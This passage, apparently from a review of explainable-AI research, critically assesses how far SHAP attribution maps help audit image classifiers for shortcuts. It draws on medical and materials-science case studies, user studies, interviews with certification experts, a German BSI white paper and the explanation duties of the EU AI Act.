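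Other maps were less useful. In X-rays without the lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image, far from the heart, for no reason the researchers could see. The classifier may have been using a cue that people cannot recognise, or the map may have been wrong. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP may miss a cue such as scanner noise, which is not tied to one part of the image.

The researchers also trained similar networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The SHAP map of one image highlighted both the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, and the boundary of the eye. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma, so doctors compare it with the size of the cup inside the disc. To test whether the networks used size alone, the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two groups of patients. The smallest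 enlargement tested raised the AUC of the network trained on discs alone to 1.0, so the visible area strongly affected its output.

This test does not prove that the network trained on full photographs uses disc size, because enlarging a mask differs from enlarging a disc. But a network that measures the cup and one that measures only the disc could have similar SHAP maps, so a highlight in the right place is not enough to show which of these a network measures.

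On full X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an outside American collection, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. Such low scores would be expected if the networks had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest, but the unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop, since their training included no full X-rays. The networks trained on full images also did poorly, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

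### A mismatch in materials science

SHAP maps can also be hard to reconcile with a classifier that performs well. Ehrich, May and Eder (2025), in *Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data*, trained a network on simulations of copper-nickel alloys under a sliding load. The network took an image of a slice through the metal and metadata such as the nickel content, pressure and time, and predicted how the metal was deforming at that moment and which type of deformation would dominate in the end. On slices from parts of the metal held out of training, it was right more than 95% of the time about the current state and about 99% of the time about the final one.

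The researchers computed SHAP maps for the images with the partition-based method. Most of the maps highlighted features that made intuitive sense, but in many cases the highlighted regions did not match the class the network predicted. Even when the researchers also considered the SHAP values for the same sample's metadata, they often found it hard to form a coherent explanation.

The set-up could explain this without any failure of SHAP. To save computation, the researchers held the metadata fixed while they hid parts of the image. Suppose the metadata alone give the predicted class a score of 0.9, and the image lowers it to 0.8. By completeness, the attributions on the map add up to −0.1, so overall the map shows evidence against the class the network chose. The map would be correct, but it would mislead a reader who expected it to justify the prediction.

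An ablation test, which removes one input, supports this explanation for some of the predictions. The network predicted the final state almost as well without the images, but much less accurately without the metadata. In one of the published examples, the image suggested one type of deformation but the metadata led the network to predict another. For the current state, however, removing either input reduced accuracy by about 40%, so the images mattered there. Ehrich and colleagues do not say how many maps failed to match or whether mismatches were more common for the final state, so it is unclear how much of the problem the metadata explain.

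The SHAP values of the metadata were also hard to read. They showed less clear trends for the final state than for the current state, although the ablation test had found that the network relied almost entirely on the metadata. The researchers' explanation is that many combinations of pressure and nickel content lead to the same final state, so no single value stands out. An auditor with only the SHAP plots, and not the simpler ablation test, could easily have underestimated the importance of the metadata.

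### Previously unknown bugs

Casper and colleagues, who ran the trojan benchmark, argue that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on a given dataset. An attribution map explains the classifier's response to an image the auditor already has, so it reveals little about how the classifier will respond to kinds of images missing from the dataset. On this view, an auditor might learn just as much by checking which test images the classifier gets right and wrong, and what those images have in common.

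The ways researchers have found shortcuts in medical classifiers give this argument some support. Among the examples that DeGrave lists, researchers compared results for patients with and without chest drains and found that detectors of a collapsed lung relied on the drains. Others photographed skin lesions before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, and found that an approved skin-cancer classifier responded to the ink. A third group edited images by hand to show that skin-lesion classifiers can use the surrounding skin. Maps helped researchers discover that a pneumonia detector recognised hospitals by their text markers, but they also compared groups of patients.

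The horse photographs are the best counterexample. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the tags would probably have remained undetected without methods like theirs. The tags were easy to see, since 20 random horse photographs have about a 99% chance of including at least one with a tag, but people had no reason to think the tags mattered until they saw the map. A simple comparison of results for horses with and without tags would also have exposed the problem, but somebody would first have had to think of tags. The aeroplane padding is a second example, although finding it took a cluster analysis of the maps.

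The small number of published discoveries is also an imperfect measure of how often SHAP reveals a problem. Developers who find a shortcut with SHAP while debugging their own model will usually fix it and have little reason to write a paper. The literature may therefore leave out many successes as well as failures, and nobody has established how many of either.

Case reports cannot show how reliable a method is. The horse audit shows that attribution maps can lead people to an unknown shortcut, and the COVID-19 audit shows that SHAP-type maps can point to cues that later tests confirm. Neither shows how often maps miss a shortcut, because the shortcuts that auditors miss don't get reported.

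Failed audits seldom appear in print, partly because the auditors do not know that they have failed. A team may publish a map that shows no obvious problem as evidence that its classifier is sound, as the early COVID-19 teams did. Those failures came to light only because other researchers re-examined the same kind of classifier. Auditors can also miss a flaw by checking too few maps. If a fifth of horse photographs contain a tag, three chosen at random have a 51% chance of including none with a tag, so the audit can miss the problem even if the maps highlight every tag present. It takes 14 photographs to bring that chance below 5%.

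To estimate the miss rate reliably, researchers would have to choose a set of classifiers in advance, publish the audit result for each one, including those where they found no shortcut, and then test them all on images without the likely shortcuts. Developers would also have to cooperate, and the skin-cancer audit suggests that some would refuse.

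## What users, certification experts and regulators have found

An attribution map helps an audit only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Some researchers have tested whether people agree with SHAP's division of credit, or which maps they like best. Others have tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's outputs, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Certification experts and regulators also have to decide whether a map can count as evidence that a system is safe.

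### Dividing credit as people do

Lundberg and Lee included two small user studies in their 2017 paper, neither of which involved images. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. In the first, 30 people learned how a sickness score depends on two symptoms. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for one with both, and 0 for one with neither. The participants then divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough.

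In the second study, 52 people read a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Together the men earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer, and the participants divided the money among them.

The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They report only the most common answer in each study, so it is unclear how many participants answered differently. The sickness score is also an easy test, because any method that treats the two symptoms alike and satisfies completeness must give 1 and 1.

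Lundberg and Lee state the assumption behind these studies, that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. But people who understand a model can divide the credit in a sensible and perhaps fair way and still mislead others about what happens when something changes. An attribution of 1 for the cough suggests that the cough raises the score, but the score rises from 2 to 5 if the cough clears up. In the other story, the second man gets $2, although the group would have earned the same $5 without him.

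Auditors have a harder task because they do not know the classifier's rule in advance. A radiologist expects a pneumonia detector to use the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs will look right to them, even if the map is wrong and the classifier relies on a text marker on the X-ray.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) measured understanding by asking people to predict what a classifier would do. They gathered data from 1,150 people on the same marketplace. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new images.

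During the study phase, one group saw only the images and predictions. Six other groups also saw attribution maps, each from a different method. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, which software had computed without using the classifier. Nobody saw a map while guessing, because a map could give away the prediction without helping anyone to understand the classifier. After screening, about 30 people remained in each group for each of three tasks:

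- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned to rely on the background, which was snow or grass. Half of the examples were misclassified, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animals.
- **Leaves.** The images came from two plant families whose leaves are hard to tell apart by shape, and the participants were not botanists.
- **Foxes.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the examples were again misclassified.

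The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds.

| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
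| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. No method helped for foxes. The overall effects were moderate at best. The type of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores for huskies and wolves and 4% for leaves.

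The husky task is the closest of the three to an audit, because the classifier relied on a shortcut. Grad-CAM raised the proportion of correct guesses by 21 percentage points, which is good evidence that a map can help people identify such a shortcut. However, half of the participants' examples were mistakes, so they could see huskies on snow that the classifier had called wolves. Auditors often lack this advantage, because an ordinary test set usually contains far fewer such examples. When Adebayo and colleagues tested people on a shortcut in a dog-breed classifier, the typical participant who saw SmoothGrad maps was undecided about whether to recommend the classifier.

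Colin and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested, Integrated Gradients, helped significantly with leaves but not with the other two tasks. Occlusion, which hides parts of the image as KernelSHAP does, helped only with huskies and wolves. These results make it plausible that SHAP maps would help with some tasks and not others, but they do not show which. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method, such as SHAP, would cost about $50 per task.

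The study also concludes from its control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the control group did slightly worse than the group without maps on two tasks but slightly better on the third.

### Why maps did not help with foxes

Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether the failure arose because the maps of foxes were less accurate, but the results did not explain it. Across the other two tasks, the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful to people. Researchers often use deletion to compare variants of SHAP, as in the tests of ViT Shapley, ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP. A better deletion score may mean that a map ranks pixels more accurately, but it is not evidence that an auditor will learn more from the map.

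Another possibility is that some maps are too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how well JPEG could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive, and the maps of foxes were not noticeably more complex than the others.

The researchers favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the reader still does not know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. Location was enough for huskies and wolves because snow and grass look different. To test this explanation, the researchers used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The maps helped less when the regions looked more similar.

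That correlation was strong, but it was calculated from only three tasks, which also differed in the classifier, the images and how much participants already knew. The explanation is still convincing because it fits the glaucoma audit by Sourget and colleagues, where a SHAP map highlighted the optic disc but could not show what the classifier measured there.

For an auditor, this suggests that maps are most useful for shortcuts that are visibly separate from the proper evidence, such as a text marker or a source tag. They are much less useful when the classifier relies on the wrong feature within the right region. Other kinds of explanation may not solve this problem. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study with artificial images, in which the researchers knew exactly which features biased the classifier. Neither counterfactual images nor concept-based explanations helped people identify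 those features.

### Maps that people prefer

The two most direct user studies of SHAP maps of images mainly asked people which map they preferred. Rashid and colleagues showed 20 graduate students four photographs of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no deep knowledge of explanation methods. For each photograph, they ranked four maps by how much each helped them understand the prediction, without knowing which method had produced which map.

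ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, and the grid-based partition explainer came last in almost half. The difference between the two was highly significant. ShapBPT's leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary, but they still recommend ShapBPT as the default method based on its results.

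The students said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were clear, with little noise or blur. ShapBPT differs from the partition explainer only in how it divides the image, so their preference may depend more on how neatly the regions follow the object than on whether the attributions are right.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran a larger study of MorphoSHAP with 150 ImageNet photographs and about 43 participants, who each looked at 20 photographs. In the first part, participants saw one map and a masked version of the photograph that showed only the most important area. They chose what the object was from four options or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. In the second part, participants saw the full photograph, its correct label and the maps from all four methods, and chose the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

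The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Method | Ranked first, ShapBPT study | Preferred, MorphoSHAP study | Object recognised, MorphoSHAP study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | Not included | 60.1% | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 51% | 24.6% | 85.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 15.2% | 91.7% |
| LIME | 10% | Not included | Not included |
| Partition explainer | 6% | Not reported | 81.6% |

People preferred MorphoSHAP to Grad-CAM by four to one, yet their object recognition rate was two percentage points higher with Grad-CAM. That difference is too small to show that Grad-CAM is better, but it does show that people can strongly prefer a method without performing better with it. Grad-CAM was also the most useful method in the husky task, although people in both preference studies liked its blurred maps less than the sharper alternatives.

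Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the object. Their statistical test does not support this, because it shows only that at least two of the four methods differ, and Grad-CAM had the best result. They describe MorphoSHAP as the fastest to use, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image, but the differences in time were not significant. They also report 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 photographs each would produce 860.

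A more basic problem for auditors is that the recognition task favours maps that highlight the object, whether or not the classifier used it. If a classifier identifies boats by the water around them, a participant shown a correct map might see only water and fail to guess "boat". A map that wrongly highlighted the hull would make the right guess more likely. The preference question has the same bias. Participants knew the correct label but not what the classifier used, so they could only judge whether a map highlighted what they themselves would have looked at.

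### What certification experts expect

Certification normally depends on documents, tests and calculations that an independent body compares with a standard. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for electronic systems with a safety function. The manufacturer first identifies situations that could endanger people and assesses the risk of each. It must then use suitable methods to avoid systematic errors and show that the probability of a random component failure stays below a set limit. A SHAP map does not fit easily into this process because it gives no probability of failure.

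Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 to find out whether explanation methods could still contribute. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland and knew something about both certification and explanation methods. Some had successfully used explanation methods to find errors in a model, to check during development whether it behaved plausibly, or to understand their data better.

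SHAP was commonly used, mainly because the software is free and easy to apply. The experts knew about the published criticisms and doubted its performance and reliability. But they had no clear way to choose a better method, because people use explanations for too many purposes for any single measure of quality to cover, so practitioners often chose whatever was easy to implement.

The experts also described projects that had failed. Sometimes the intended readers could not understand the explanations, or specialists had no time to look at them. In other cases, an explanation suggested a correlation, but nobody on the team knew enough about both AI and the subject to check it. Some methods gave results that the teams could not reproduce. Several interviewees doubted that explanations make users trust a system for good reasons, because the explanation method is itself a black box to users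 who do not understand it.

The interviewees were divided on the role of explanation methods in certification. Some expected the methods to have little influence, either because performance thresholds are already sufficient or because explanations of complex systems cannot be reliable and complete enough. The others, including many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so anything that helps to find defects should be part of it. Even they regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property). Nearly all the interviewees thought that explainability either cannot be measured properly or can be measured only with user studies.

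At least one safety standard, ISO 21448 for road vehicles, is closer to the second group's view. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether a model's decisions depend on relevant data or on artefacts, and this analysis can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion. For an image classifier, this means checking for shortcuts. A pass calls for caution, because the planted-flaw experiments showed that a map can look clean even when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

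### Evidence that nobody checks

Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but assume that it describes the real product and have no process for checking whether it is correct. Manufacturers of ordinary products can also submit false evidence, but with explanation methods an honest manufacturer may do so unknowingly. For example, a developer could compute a SHAP map with an unsuitable blur and submit it in good faith, and a certifier who only checked that the file contained a map would accept it.

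Fresz and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do with current methods. Or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced the explanations, which would require much more AI expertise than certifiers need now.

Another expert explained why testing a few examples works less well for AI than for ordinary software. Testers usually assume that inputs fall into groups that the software treats alike, so one test from each group is enough. They also assume that a competent programmer will not write code that fails in completely unpredictable ways. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network. Two radiographs may look equivalent to a certifier, but the classifier can treat them differently because only one has a text marker. SHAP maps have the same problem as ordinary tests because each map covers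 only one image.

One interviewee with a background in neuroscience had a more fundamental objection. People often justify a quick, intuitive decision afterwards with reasons that do not match their real motives. On this view, explanation methods do the same for a model, and only the full calculation from input to output is a true explanation. Fresz and colleagues reply that a good method could summarise the calculation correctly. A Shapley value summarises real scores from the model, so it is more than an invented justification. But a correct summary can still omit what the reader needs, such as whether removing a marker would change the diagnosis.

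The interviews are useful because the experts know how certification works in practice, but the interviews do not measure how well any method performs. Fresz and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional networks, and all came from a few neighbouring countries. They argue that more interviews would have added little because the main opinions had converged. That may be true of similar experts, but people at a medical regulator or a large AI developer might hold different views.

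### The German white paper

A white paper of 6 January 2025 from BSI, the German information security office, covers methods that explain a model's outputs after training, including SHAP. BSI accepts that these methods can help researchers learn from data and companies improve their models. It has doubts about using them in assessment procedures and consumer protection, where the person relying on an explanation may have different interests from the company providing it.

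The industry association Silicon Saxony (2025), in *BSI: White paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, summarises two of the reasons. Explanations can be manipulated, and they are subject to the disagreement problem, in which different methods explain the same decision differently and nobody can tell which is right. Even SHAP alone can give conflicting explanations, because its attributions depend on the baseline.

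BSI wrote the white paper partly for experts on the committees working out how to apply the European Union's AI Act. It wanted them to know about these problems before they rely on explanation methods. One expert whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed worried that committee members are too busy with other duties to keep up with research on explanations. Two interviewees doubted that technical standards bodies should decide how much explanation society needs, since this is a political question.

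### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act places its main explanation duties on "high-risk" systems. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), a system can qualify as high-risk either by falling under a product law listed in Annex I and needing an independent conformity assessment, or by having a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The paper identifies three layers of duties.

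| Provision | Who must act | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider, which develops or sells the system | Technical documentation of its design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
| Articles 13 and 14 | The provider | Instructions that cover the system's purpose, abilities and limitations, how to interpret its outputs, and how people can oversee it |
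| Article 86 | The deployer, which uses the system | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, for the people it affects |

Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. If a hospital's classifier counts as high-risk only because of a product law in Annex I, its patients would not get an explanation under this article, but the provider's duties would still apply.

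None of these duties, as Sovrano and colleagues describe them, mentions SHAP or any other explanation method. The law mostly concerns what an explanation contains and whether it is reasonably clear. However, Sovrano and colleagues argue that such laws implicitly require explanation methods when the model is a black box. A provider could avoid that need by using a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) calls this the simplest form of global explanation, one that covers the whole model. For images, simple models can be much less accurate, as they were in Lin and Fukuyama's tests on handwritten digits.

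The three duties also require different kinds of information. A SHAP map explains one score for one image, so it suits explaining an individual decision better than documenting a whole system. For the instructions, a plain test result may be more useful than a map. If a classifier becomes less accurate on radiographs without text markers, a hospital needs to know, and the provider can measure the drop directly.

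A map may not be enough to explain even an individual decision. Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a question that helps its intended audience understand. The explanation does not have to suit each person, and the legal standard may be what an "average" patient would understand. But an average patient who sees a patch of colour on a radiograph still does not know what the classifier found there.

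In 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Bordt and colleagues argued that explanations computed after training are too ambiguous to achieve the law's transparency goals when the parties have conflicting interests. They recommended that lawmakers first decide what they want explanation requirements to achieve, because other measures can often achieve the same goals better.

### Scoring SHAP against the Act

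Sovrano and colleagues are more optimistic about SHAP. They collected 30 published surveys, which covered more than 100 explanation methods, and concentrated on methods that appeared in at least ten of them. They then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. These are four of the methods:

| Property | SHAP | LIME | Decision trees | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that matter | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
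| Leaves out only features that do not matter | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Decision trees here are simple models trained to imitate a black-box model, and DiCE looks for small changes to the input that would change the decision. Sovrano and colleagues estimate how well a method suits an article of the Act by weighting the method's scores according to whether the article makes each property mandatory, partly required or optional. They also consider whether the method explains single decisions or the whole model, and whether the explanation is due before or after the decision.

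The first two scores for SHAP are hard to accept for image classifiers. Sovrano and colleagues give them to exact SHAP values and note that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. But exact values can also fail on both criteria. As the earlier radiograph examples showed, a marker that affects the classifier's score can get a value of 0, and a border that has no effect on the classifier can get a nonzero value if the fill matches the visible parts.

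The score of 4 for resisting manipulation is also limited, because Sovrano and colleagues define this property as resistance to altered inputs. It does not cover a developer who alters the classifier, which is the more serious risk when a company submits its own maps for assessment. The large gap between the scores for SHAP and LIME is also surprising, because a scaffolding classifier can deceive both.

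The scores are limited evidence because of how they were produced. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one after reviewing the literature and discussing their disagreements. The scores compare the ten methods with one another, so a 5 means that SHAP did well in this group, not that its explanations are correct. They also rate each method in general rather than its performance on images. The study covers only methods that work with any type of model, so it leaves out Grad-CAM, for example.

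Sovrano and colleagues offer their compliance scores as a guide to choosing promising methods, and warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. A provider could reasonably use the scores to shortlist methods, but a certifier would still have to check the classifier, baseline and maps that the provider submitted.
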